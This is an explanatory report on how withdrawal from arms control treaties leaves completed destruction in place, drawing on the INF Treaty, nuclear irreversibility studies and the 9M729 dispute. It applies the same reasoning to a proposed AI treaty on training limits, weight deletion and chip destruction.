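# Irreversible Early Steps in Arms Control and AI Treaties: What Survives When a State Leaves

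## What leaving a treaty changes and what it leaves in place

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and some also require states to destroy weapons they already own. A state can usually leave such an agreement after a few months' notice. It is then free to build again, but it does not get back the weapons it destroyed. For example, in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the history that accompanies the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The United States' withdrawal on 2 August 2019 ended the treaty but did not restore those missiles.

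Negotiators can plan for a state's withdrawal by *front-loading* an agreement, which means scheduling the hardest-to-undo obligations first so that they are complete before any party leaves. Such an agreement can have a lasting effect even if it later fails. The effect has limits, because a state that has destroyed a weapon usually keeps engineers and factories that could make another. How long the effect lasts has varied a good deal between missiles, chemical weapons, nuclear material and the small nuclear arsenal that South Africa dismantled. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, which researchers have proposed restricting by treaty. Such a treaty could require states to delete trained AI models or destroy the computer chips that run them.

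### Three kinds of obligation

Article I of the INF Treaty puts three obligations into one sentence. Each party had to eliminate its missiles, "not have such systems thereafter", and carry out the treaty's other duties, which included letting in inspectors. Destroying a missile is a *completed act*, because the obligation is fulfilled once a state has done it. The promise not to have such missiles afterwards is a *continuing ban*, which a state has to obey for as long as the treaty lasts. Admitting inspectors is a *continuing duty*, which requires the state to cooperate each time a team arrives.

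The INF Treaty's missile destruction, inspections and ban ended at different times. Destruction finished in May 1991. Each side could make short-notice inspections for 13 years after the treaty entered into force, with up to 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspection rights ended on 31 May 2001, according to *INF Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that follows arms agreements. The ban on making, testing or possessing the missiles lasted another 18 years, during which the two countries monitored each other by satellite.

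In arms control, *elimination* means destroying an item by an agreed procedure so that nobody can use it again for its original purpose. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors from the other side attended and confirmed that the procedure was complete. A one-time act such as elimination therefore depends on a continuing duty, such as admitting inspectors, while it is under way. Without those inspectors in 1990, each government would have had much weaker grounds in 2019 for believing that the other's old missiles were gone.

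The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted at a UN conference in 1969, sets out the general rules on ending treaties. (The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.) Under Article 70, the parties to a treaty that has ended no longer have to perform it, but any right, obligation or legal situation created by carrying it out before it ended stays in place. A state that leaves a ban may therefore start building what was banned on the day its exit takes effect, and inspectors lose their right of entry. Exit does not affect the duty to destroy a missile that has already been cut up, because the state has already performed that duty.

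A state that leaves a valid treaty has no right under Article 70 to ask the other parties to reverse what the treaty has done, for example by restoring missiles it gave up. Article 69 provides such a right when a treaty was invalid from the start, for instance because one state extracted it by an unlawful threat of force. A party may then ask the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. Under Article 44, a state that leaves a valid treaty must also leave the whole of it unless the treaty or the other parties allow otherwise, so a government that wants to escape a ban also gives up its right to inspect.

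The effect of leaving a treaty depends heavily on timing, because exit releases a state only from the steps it has promised but not yet taken. The state may keep any missile it has not destroyed by the day it leaves. The INF Treaty gave the parties 18 months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years for the rest, yet either could leave on six months' notice. A party that gave notice on the first day would have been out a year before the first deadline.

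What each side learns from inspections also remains after a state leaves. When the two governments signed the treaty, they exchanged the locations of their missile bases and the number of missiles at each, and inspectors then visited the bases to check. In 2019, neither government could take back what the other had learned, although the information was old by then.

### The "extraordinary events" clause

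Most arms control treaties have nearly the same exit clause. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests", and it must usually state those events in its notice of withdrawal. According to *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms control agreements, this wording appears in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the INF Treaty and several others.

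The phrase "if it decides" lets the leaving state judge for itself whether events are extraordinary, though there are still serious legal questions about what would count. In the United States, the president could make that finding and send the INF notice without consulting Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

Governments have used the clause for different reasons. North Korea invoked it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. When the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to new states and groups since 1972, not anything the other party had done. In 2019, the United States justified leaving the INF Treaty by citing a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, that it said violated the treaty.

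*The Irreversibility Paradox* argues that most states would refuse to sign an agreement they could never leave, because they cannot foresee what they will need for their security. Negotiators therefore include exits even when they want lasting limits. The study also found, somewhat to its authors' surprise, that the more flexible agreements were more durable. Six very mixed cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the authors call their analysis a "first cut". But if states will sign only agreements they can leave, any lasting effect has to come from something other than a ban on leaving.

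Leaving is also quick. The table compares the INF Treaty with the *New START Treaty* of 2010, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons worldwide. The Convention's exit terms are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under *CWC Treaty Article XVI*.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice before exit | Who receives the notice |
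|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The other party |
| New START | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months from receipt, unless the notice gives a later date | The other party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, its depositary and the UN Security Council |

If a treaty has no exit clause but its parties meant to allow withdrawal, the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice. All three treaties set shorter notice periods.

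A notice period gives the parties time to change their minds. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any point before it takes effect. In February 2019 the United States said it would consider doing so if Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance within the six-month notice period, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019). Russia did not, and the treaty lapsed. The notice period also gives the other side time to prepare. How soon the leaving state will have new weapons depends on its *reconstitution time*, the time it needs to regain a capability it gave up, counted from the decision to do so, rather than on the length of the notice period. A state that has kept everything it needs could be ready on the day its notice runs out.

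### Withdrawal, expiry, suspension and breach

Withdrawal is one party's choice, made under the treaty's terms. It ends a treaty that has only two parties, but if there are more, the others remain in it.

A treaty can expire without any state deciding to leave or giving reasons. New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its text allowed. Any further limits would have needed a new deal or voluntary restraint (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia had proposed in September 2025 that both countries keep to the central limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Nearly eight months after the treaty expired, the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in force between them, and the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says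 US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

Suspending a treaty pauses the obligation to perform it without ending the treaty. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western military support for Ukraine, but did not withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties need not perform a treaty during a suspension, though they should avoid anything that would obstruct a resumption. The grounds for suspension are fairly narrow and include the treaty's own provisions, the consent of all parties and a serious breach by the other side. New START's article on duration and exit provides for withdrawal but not suspension. These legal limits did little to help the United States in practice, because a suspension has much the same effect on inspections as an exit, and this one came without the three months' notice that a withdrawal would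 have required.

A treaty can also collapse because a party breaks it. The Vienna Convention defines a *material breach* as either repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. After a material breach of a two-party treaty, the injured party may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, but any one of them may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A breach of a disarmament treaty is a good example, since one state's secret arsenal threatens all the others.

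A state that cheats on a treaty gives no notice. The United States assessed that Russia began secretly developing the 9M729 missile in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before either government moved to leave the INF Treaty. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of violations of its own. The treaty's end combined several of these routes. The United States alleged a breach, then suspended its participation and gave notice of withdrawal on the same day, 2 February 2019. Russia suspended its participation in response, and the treaty lapsed six months later, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recounts.

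### Legal duties that continue after exit

A state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Negotiators can therefore write a *survival clause*, which keeps a duty legally binding on a state after it has left. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar but weaker provision. Under the third paragraph of its exit article, a state that withdraws must still fulfil its duties under other rules of international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. A state that left the convention could therefore rebuild a stockpile without breaching either agreement, but it would still have no right to use it.

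Survival clauses and completed acts are both meant to last after a state leaves a treaty, but they do so in different ways. Suppose a treaty requires a state to demolish a factory and never rebuild it, even after leaving. Once the state leaves, the factory is still gone, and replacing it would take money and time. The promise never to rebuild it, however, depends on whether the government is willing to keep it after abandoning the rest of the treaty.

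Survival clauses are still useful because if a state breaks one, other governments have legal grounds to protest and perhaps to impose sanctions. A clause can also cover conduct that demolition does not address, such as sharing designs with a third country. It need not weaken with time, whereas the effect of a demolition does and ends once the state has rebuilt.

### The AI terms

No treaty requires a state to delete an AI model, destroy AI chips or close a data centre. The most detailed public draft of an agreement to halt the advance of AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published it in November 2025.

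Governments have agreed to far less. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to set up a channel for talks on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

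Current AI models consist mainly of *model weights*, numbers that determine how a model responds to what a user types. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. An automated process called *training* sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly as the model works through huge amounts of data. The finished weights are files, and anyone who has the files can copy them exactly. Running a trained model to get answers is called *inference*.

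Both training and inference use *AI chips*, processors specialised for this arithmetic, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Companies keep them in *data centres*, buildings equipped to power and cool so many chips.

Training runs are usually measured by their total *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The MIRI draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At that speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would need about 12 days. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

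DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already falls in the prohibited range. Scher and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fixed limit also loosens over time as *algorithmic efficiency* improves, meaning that developers need less computation to reach a given level of AI capability. The same 10²⁴ FLOP then produces a more capable model.

The draft's main restrictions, such as the limit on training and the duty to open data centres to inspectors, are continuing obligations, so by default they would not bind a state that had left. Deleting a set of weights or crushing a chip would be a completed act, which leaving would not undo.

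## What makes a step hard to undo

A state that leaves a treaty can usually replace what it destroyed, so the value of destroying something early depends on how hard it is to replace. Disarmament specialists call this *irreversibility*, the degree to which undoing a step is slow, costly and visible to others.

Hardly any disarmament step is literally irreversible, because a country that has built a weapon once can work out how to build it again. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) instead treated irreversibility as a scale, based on how costly and difficult a step would be to reverse. They wrote the study for VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on checking compliance with treaties. They preferred to call a country that has given up its nuclear weapons "unarmed" rather than "disarmed", since it could arm again.

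Researchers now usually judge how hard a step is to undo by the cost, technical difficulty and time involved in reversing it, and by the chance that other governments will notice. A step can be hard to undo by one measure and easy by another. A state that has taken the warheads off its missiles can put them back within days, but if it does so on a large scale, satellites may well spot it. A small secret workshop for warhead parts would take longer to set up but be harder to find.

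*The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Muti, Christopher and Stott, 2023) compares two ways a country can put highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, out of use: diluting it to a lower grade or locking it in a store under seals. Dilution is harder to undo because the country would have to enrich the uranium again rather than just break the seals. Weak steps can still add up. If the country also dismantles its enrichment machines and its plant for turning uranium into metal, it has three things to restore, which gives outsiders three chances to notice.

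Some steps are much quicker to take than to undo, which makes them good candidates for an early deadline. Cliff and colleagues describe one that Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar, proposed for nuclear warheads. Most modern warheads have a *pit* at their centre, a hollow sphere of plutonium or highly enriched uranium with a narrow tube leading into it. If technicians push steel wire through the tube until it fills the sphere, the surrounding explosives can no longer compress the pit enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Bunn thought that a country could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks. To repair one, it would have to take the warhead apart, cut the pit open, remove the wire, remake the pit and reassemble the warhead.

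Inspectors can confirm that a country has stuffed its pits, and they may later detect an attempt to repair them, but they cannot stop the repair. Stopping it would require other governments that are willing to act on what the inspectors find.

### From a working group to a scale

The term "irreversibility" entered arms control in the early 1990s, when the United States and Russia were dismantling large numbers of warheads. Each wanted to know that the other would not put the *fissile material* (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium) into new ones. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin launched a programme on "safeguards, transparency and irreversibility" and set up a joint working group to run it. For this group, irreversibility meant that neither country would build new weapons from material it had declared surplus.

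Russia ended the group's work in autumn 1995. According to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), the group collapsed over its other task, accounting for the warheads themselves, because Russia regarded its warhead stores as more sensitive than its pit stores. Parts of the work on fissile material continued under separate agreements.

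The word then spread to the review conferences that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold roughly every five years. The treaty itself does not contain the word, as a working paper for a later review conference notes. In 2000 the members agreed on 13 "practical steps" towards nuclear disarmament, the fifth of which was to apply the principle of irreversibility to disarmament and arms reductions. In 2010 they committed to applying it, along with verifiability and transparency, when carrying out their treaty obligations. Neither document defined irreversibility, and Switzerland commissioned the VERTIC study partly to fill that gap.

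Cliff and colleagues proposed five possible end states for a country that gives up nuclear weapons, each adding to the one before:

1. The country dismantles all its warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons.
2. It also destroys the pits.
3. It also destroys all its highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and lets inspectors monitor all its nuclear facilities.
4. It also eliminates the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel (*reprocessing*).
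5. It also eliminates every other nuclear facility, including power reactors.

They built the scale around fissile material because they regarded it as the bottleneck, the input whose loss delays rebuilding the most. A country with fissile material can build an assembly plant fairly easily and discreetly, but the plant is useless without the material. For an imaginary developing country with ten bombs, they thought the fifth level might put rearmament a decade or more away.

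The IPNDV, a disarmament verification partnership that the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative created, took up the question in 2018. One of its working groups distinguished "adequate" irreversibility from "total" irreversibility, which it considered unattainable. It named cost, difficulty, time and the likelihood of detection as the criteria for adequacy, but did not settle how much of each would be enough.

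How hard a step should be to undo may depend on how many weapons remain. In *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Pilat (2024), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, recalls an older benchmark that rebuilding a dismantled weapon should ideally take at least as much time and money as making a new one. Pilat thinks this may be good enough while arsenals are large but will look different as numbers fall. Ten secretly rebuilt warheads would matter far more to a rival with none than to a rival with thousands.

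In a May 2025 study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Mayhew and colleagues split disarmament into nine steps and made rough estimates of how long each would take to reverse. They generally assumed that the country wants at least ten weapons.

| Step | Time to reverse, or delay it adds | Effect on irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Taking warheads off missiles and aircraft | Fairly easy to reverse; no figure | Limited |
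| Monitoring stored warheads and pits | Technically easy to reverse; no figure | Limited |
| Destroying pits | Months to a year with a working pit factory, otherwise years | Moderate |
| Stopping pit production | Months or years | Moderate |
| Destroying or disabling pit factories | Several years | Significant |
| Making fissile material unusable in weapons | At least two to five years | Significant |
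| Destroying or disabling military plants that make fissile material | About five years, or less with a large civilian nuclear industry | Significant |
| Ending investment in weapons design laboratories | No figure | Significant |
| Destroying all enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones | Five to ten years, perhaps longer | Significant |

These estimates are expert judgements, since no large nuclear power has ever disarmed and then rearmed. The time needed also depends on how much effort a government makes. The American wartime Manhattan Project produced the first bombs in about four years with almost no existing nuclear industry. A government willing to spend on that scale might rearm sooner than the longer estimates, especially if it wanted only a few weapons.

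### "Practically irrecoverable"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has dealt with a version of this problem since the 1960s. Nuclear plants produce waste containing small amounts of uranium or plutonium, and inspectors cannot sensibly track every trace forever. The agency may stop monitoring material once it is "practically irrecoverable". Some member states argued early on that this test should be economic as well as technical, because a recovery method might be feasible but far too expensive to use.

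The agency has never formally defined the phrase, and Mayhew and colleagues think this was probably deliberate. A group of consultants tried to write technical criteria in 1989, but could not say what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice. They also could not find a rule that fit waste from different kinds of nuclear fuel, which varies widely in plutonium content. Two IAEA staff members, Abdul Fattah and Nikolai Khlebnikov, proposed their own criteria in 1991, but conceded that universal criteria would be unrealistic because waste comes in so many forms and concentrations. Mayhew and Sokov, in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, also conclude that the material is too varied for universal criteria to be realistic.

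An economic test is also hard to apply because whether recovery is worth the expense depends on who is paying. An electricity company would never extract a few grams of plutonium from a tonne of waste, but a government that badly wanted a bomb might. A treaty that requires states to put something beyond recovery therefore has to specify who might try to recover it, or leave inspectors to judge each case.

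### Four premises for front-loading

Cliff and colleagues imagine a country that gives up its last nuclear weapon and changes its mind a year later, perhaps under a new leader. If it had left its uranium stocks and enrichment plants until the end, it would probably still have most of them, because a year is too short to get rid of them. If it had got rid of them first, while it still had warheads to dismantle, it would have to rebuild an industry before it could make a bomb. They conclude that states should dispose of their stocks and plants as early as possible.

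Put generally, the case for front-loading has four premises:

1. Leaving an agreement cannot undo a completed act.
2. The thing destroyed was a bottleneck.
3. Rebuilding it takes longer than other states need to notice and respond, or costs more than the state gains by leaving.
4. Rivals will agree to the step.

The first premise holds in law because leaving a treaty releases a state only from duties it has not yet performed. It can still fail in practice if the state never completed the act. A country that declares and destroys ten bombs may have hidden an eleventh. In 2018 North Korea said it had destroyed its nuclear test site at Punggye-ri, but it invited only foreign journalists to watch, not technical inspectors. Observers now suspect it is rebuilding the site.

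Giving up a facility or weapon may not constrain a country that has a spare stock or a substitute. Closing enrichment plants makes little difference to a country that already has enough highly enriched uranium. Scrapping missiles may not disarm a country that can put its bombs on aircraft, including civilian ones if necessary.

The third premise can hold because of either the time or the cost of rebuilding, so a critic has to rule out both. The argument from time fails if the state can rebuild quickly or secretly, or if nobody would respond anyway. The argument from cost fails if the state wants the weapon badly enough. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons despite limited resources and international sanctions. Mayhew and colleagues suspect that any government that decided to rearm would consider its situation grave enough to justify the cost. If they are right, cost will deter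 less determined states but not the most determined ones, and the argument depends mainly on time.

A state's refusal is enough to refute the fourth. The fourth also conflicts with the third, because the steps that delay rebuilding the longest are often the ones governments most dislike. Mayhew and colleagues rate closing all enrichment and reprocessing plants as the most reliable of their nine steps, but doubt that negotiators would accept it, because many countries depend on nuclear power. States also want to keep some flexibility in case their security worsens.

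### How much time a step buys

The time route in the third premise can be written as a subtraction:

margin = reconstitution time − detection time − response time

Reconstitution time and detection time both start when the state decides to rebuild. Response time starts when others find out and ends when they have acted effectively. A positive margin means they can do this before the state has its weapon back.

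The figures below are invented to show how the sum works and do not describe any real weapon. All are in months.

| Case | Rebuild | Detect | Respond | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rebuilding | 24 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Slow rebuilding, late detection | 24 | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Fast rebuilding | 6 | 3 | 12 | −9 |
| Fast rebuilding, instant detection | 6 | 0 | 12 | −6 |

In the first case, the other states have nine months to spare. If rebuilding takes only six months, their response comes nine months too late. Better inspection would not fix this, because even if they found out on the first day, the state would have its weapon six months before their response took effect. They would need either to respond faster or to choose something to destroy that takes longer to replace.

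In the late 2000s, North Korea disabled parts of its Yongbyon nuclear complex in ways that were supposed to delay a restart by about a year. If it takes three months to detect a restart and another 12 to respond, a 12-month delay is three months too short.

Detection time is hard to predict. A state that openly leaves a treaty alerts the other parties, but it may have started prohibited work long before, as the United States says Russia did with the 9M729 missile. Exit can also end inspections when the other parties most need them.

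Reconstitution time also changes, growing as skilled workers retire and shrinking as technology improves. Mayhew and colleagues mention 3D printing, which could make pits cheaper to produce and the work harder to detect. An AI treaty would face the same problem if models became cheaper to train each year. A reconstitution time that was long enough when states signed may be too short by the time one of them leaves.

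The subtraction works best for responses such as sanctions, which do not depend on the weapon in question. The calculation changes if the response is to build the same weapon. Suppose two rivals have both destroyed it and each needs 24 months to rebuild. One starts in secret, and the other notices after three months and starts at once. The second finishes in month 27, three months behind the first. It would still finish three months behind if rebuilding took six months. Between evenly matched rivals, then, the cheat's lead equals the detection time, however long rebuilding takes. Fast rebuilding is tolerable in that case if a three-month lead is harmless, but it could be very dangerous if the first state can use those months to attack or make threats.

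### Ford's objection

Christopher Ford, a former senior US State Department official, thinks the whole vocabulary of irreversibility is misleading. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". People once built nuclear weapons from nothing, and doing it again would be much easier because everyone now knows it is possible and many understand the basics. Ford also argues that governments have no moral duty to achieve the impossible.

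One reply is that a step only has to be hard to undo. Participants in a 2024 meeting at Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, accepted that true irreversibility is nearly impossible. They proposed instead to erode a country's capabilities until rearming would take too much time and money to be politically viable. The four premises require no more than that. Ford grants that difficulty, time and expense are worth studying, but says that the word "irreversibility" leaves no room for answers that begin with "it depends". The dispute on this point is mostly about wording, and Ford has a fair case that "irreversibility" is a poor term.

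Ford's other, more serious objection is that being able to reverse disarmament can be good. Talk of degrees does not answer this. After the Cold War, the United States took thousands of warheads out of service but kept some of them intact in storage. Ford argues that without this reserve it would have cut its deployed forces much more slowly. The United States also let its weapons factories shrink until they could no longer produce significant numbers of new warheads, and Ford fears that this has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals. The claim about the reserve is plausible, but the one about Russia and China is a guess at their motives, for which Ford gives no direct evidence.

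Keeping the ability to rearm also has risks. The US National Academy of Sciences, which Cliff and colleagues cite, warned that if several countries stood ready to resume production, they might all rush to rearm in a crisis. Permitted weapons work would also make cheating easier to hide. Whether a state should give up its ability to rearm therefore depends on what its rivals give up and how quickly it would detect any cheating by them.

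### Unmaking a whole system

Ford also points out that the countries that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes for good did so amid large political changes. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had replaced military rule with democracy. This suggests destroying equipment may be only a small part of what makes disarmament last.

*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) uses concepts from the sociology of technology to describe a nuclear arsenal as the product of a large social and technical system. The system has four kinds of parts: materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. It survives only while people keep funding it, training recruits and persuading politicians that it matters. On this view, a country has to take the whole system apart to make disarmament hard to reverse.

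Ritchie borrows a distinction between "weak" and "strong" decline. In weak decline, a country stops making or using a technology but keeps everything else in place, so it can start again easily. In strong decline, the rest decays too. Skilled people retire or die, organisations lose their records, and much of the knowledge was never written down. Engineers would then have to reinvent some of it by trial and error.

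The American nuclear complex began to decline in this way in the 1990s, though no treaty required it. Senior officials lost interest after the Soviet Union collapsed, military officers had less reason to choose a nuclear career, and expertise dwindled. Critics called it "structural disarmament", and the government eventually stepped in to reverse it. The episode shows that neglect can erode such a system, and that a government can halt the decline if it acts in time. Ritchie calls the wider analysis speculative, because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed.

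If Ritchie is right, the second premise of front-loading is harder to satisfy than it looks, because some know-how always survives dismantlement and a treaty cannot set a date for its loss as it can for the destruction of materials. Early destruction helps indirectly by giving skills and institutions longer to decay while the treaty holds. However, a state that leaves after two years will still have most of its experts, even though it has lost its equipment.

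Ritchie argues that the longer a country goes without a nuclear test, the closer restarting comes to inventing the practice again. But Ritchie also finds that the commitment to stop testing depended on a plausible way to resume. Governments have since continued other kinds of weapons experiments, partly to preserve what they learned from testing.

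## The INF Treaty: missiles destroyed, then new missiles built

The INF Treaty is a good test of front-loading because the United States and the Soviet Union finished destroying their missiles 28 years before the treaty ended. The United States and Russia have since acquired new missiles with the same ranges. This history helps separate what the destruction achieved from what the ban that followed achieved.

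The main Soviet missile was the SS-20, which entered service in the mid-1970s. It could carry three nuclear warheads about 5,000 kilometres, and its crew could move it by road and hide it. From 1983 the United States responded by placing two new types of nuclear missile in Western Europe. One was the Pershing II, a *ballistic missile*, which a rocket launches on a high arc. The other was a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, a *cruise missile*, which flies on wings like a small pilotless aircraft.

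### Destroying an SS-20

The treaty's Elimination Protocol, which the U.S. Department of State publishes with the main text, has a separate procedure for each type of missile. For an SS-20 blown up at an elimination site, it worked like this:

1. The Soviet Union told the United States the date and place at least 30 days ahead.
2. Soviet crews could remove the nuclear warheads and guidance system before the missile reached the site, and the Soviet Union could keep both.
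3. An American inspector recorded the type and number of items and could ask to see inside the launch canister, the tube that held the missile.
4. Crews crushed or flattened the front section, including the *re-entry vehicles*, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.
5. They blew up the missile in its canister, then burned, crushed or blew up any fuel, nozzles or motor casings that survived.
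6. A Soviet representative and the leader of the American team both confirmed in writing that the work was complete.

On 12 May 1991, Soviet crews destroyed the last two SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range in front of American inspectors.

To eliminate the launcher, a heavy truck with machinery for raising the missile, crews took off the raising mechanism and cut each part of it into two roughly equal pieces. They had to cut away from the assembly joints so that nobody could bolt the halves together again. They also sawed at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle, but the protocol let them keep the rest of the truck. The Americans had to cut the chassis of each Pershing II launcher in half.

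Cruise missiles contain much less fuel than ballistic missiles, so crews could cut them up. They sliced each American missile's body lengthwise, cut off its wings and tail, and crushed its nose. Crews demolished fixed shelters, then dug up or blew up the foundations. They left the remains visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited.

Each side could also destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them unarmed during the first six months. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s this way. It was not allowed to collect flight data from these launches, apart from unencrypted signals needed for safety, and neither side could attach instruments to rocket stages burned on the ground. Without these rules, a government could have used the destruction of old missiles to help design new ones.

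### Totals and inspections

The figures below come from *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections*, a 1994 status report by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that ran the inspections.

| Country | Missile | Number destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | 718 |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 | 239 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 | 149 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |
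| Soviet Union | SS-5 | 6 |
| **Soviet total** | | **1,846** |
| United States | Ground-launched Tomahawk | 443 |
| United States | Pershing II | 234 |
| United States | Pershing IA | 169 |
| **American total** | | **846** |

The two countries also destroyed 1,114 launchers and 7,771 other pieces of equipment, according to Richter's history, *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. They closed 161 bases and support sites, and their inspectors made more than 630 visits in the first three years.

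Inspectors spent July and August 1988 checking the missile counts that the governments had exchanged. Without those checks, each side could have confirmed that the other had destroyed the missiles brought to the elimination sites, but would have known much less about how many remained elsewhere.

Some inspectors stayed permanently. At Votkinsk, the Russian factory that had assembled the SS-20, up to 30 Americans lived outside the gates and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let them X-ray three railcars carrying missile stages, saying the two sides had not yet agreed the scanner was ready for use. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries settled the matter in five days of meetings.

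### What the treaty left in place

The inspectors were at Votkinsk because the factory was still making missiles. It assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a second stage that looked much like the SS-20's and differed in length by only a few centimetres. The treaty allowed the SS-25 because the missile's range was above the treaty's upper limit. The Soviet Union also turned some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. American inspectors there used radiation detectors to tell the single-warhead SS-25 from the three-warhead SS-20.

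The Soviet Union therefore kept much of its *latency*, meaning the knowledge, people, materials and industry from which it could rebuild what it had given up. The treaty did not require either country to dismiss its missile designers or destroy their drawings. Both countries also kept the warheads and guidance systems. Richter notes that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads.

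The treaty also did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships. The United States cut up 443 ground-launched Tomahawks but could keep making its navy's version. To put Tomahawks back on land, it would mainly need a new launcher.

West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also owned missiles of the banned types, but the treaty did not require them to destroy these. These countries or their successor states gave up the missiles by separate decisions, and Bulgaria was the last to finish, in October 2002.

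### The 9M729 dispute

Once inspections ended in 2001, each side had only satellites and other intelligence to detect cheating. In July 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729, though it did not yet name the missile. By February 2017, American officials were telling *The New York Times* that Russia had deployed a unit armed with the missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019).

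In November 2018, Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had allegedly developed the 9M729, a ground-launched missile with a banned range. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even at a banned range. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and had also fired it over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, so if Coats was right, the exemption helped Russia hide the missile's development.

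Russia at first denied that the missile existed. It later admitted having it, but said the missile had never been tested at a banned range and could not fly that far.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine has made that hard to believe. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired two of the missiles at Ukraine in 2022 and 23 more between August and October 2025. One flew 1,200 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Images of debris published in early 2026 confirmed that Russia was using the missile. Russia could have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended, but the simpler explanation is that the American accusation was correct.

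Longer inspections might not have caught it, because the treaty's short-notice visits did not cover missile factories and the permanent teams watched for ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles.

Russia made three accusations of its own. One concerned the target missiles that the United States used in missile defence tests, although the treaty allowed research rockets under certain conditions. Another was that armed drones were ground-launched cruise missiles. Armed drones do fit the treaty's literal definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift and delivers a weapon, but they normally return to base.

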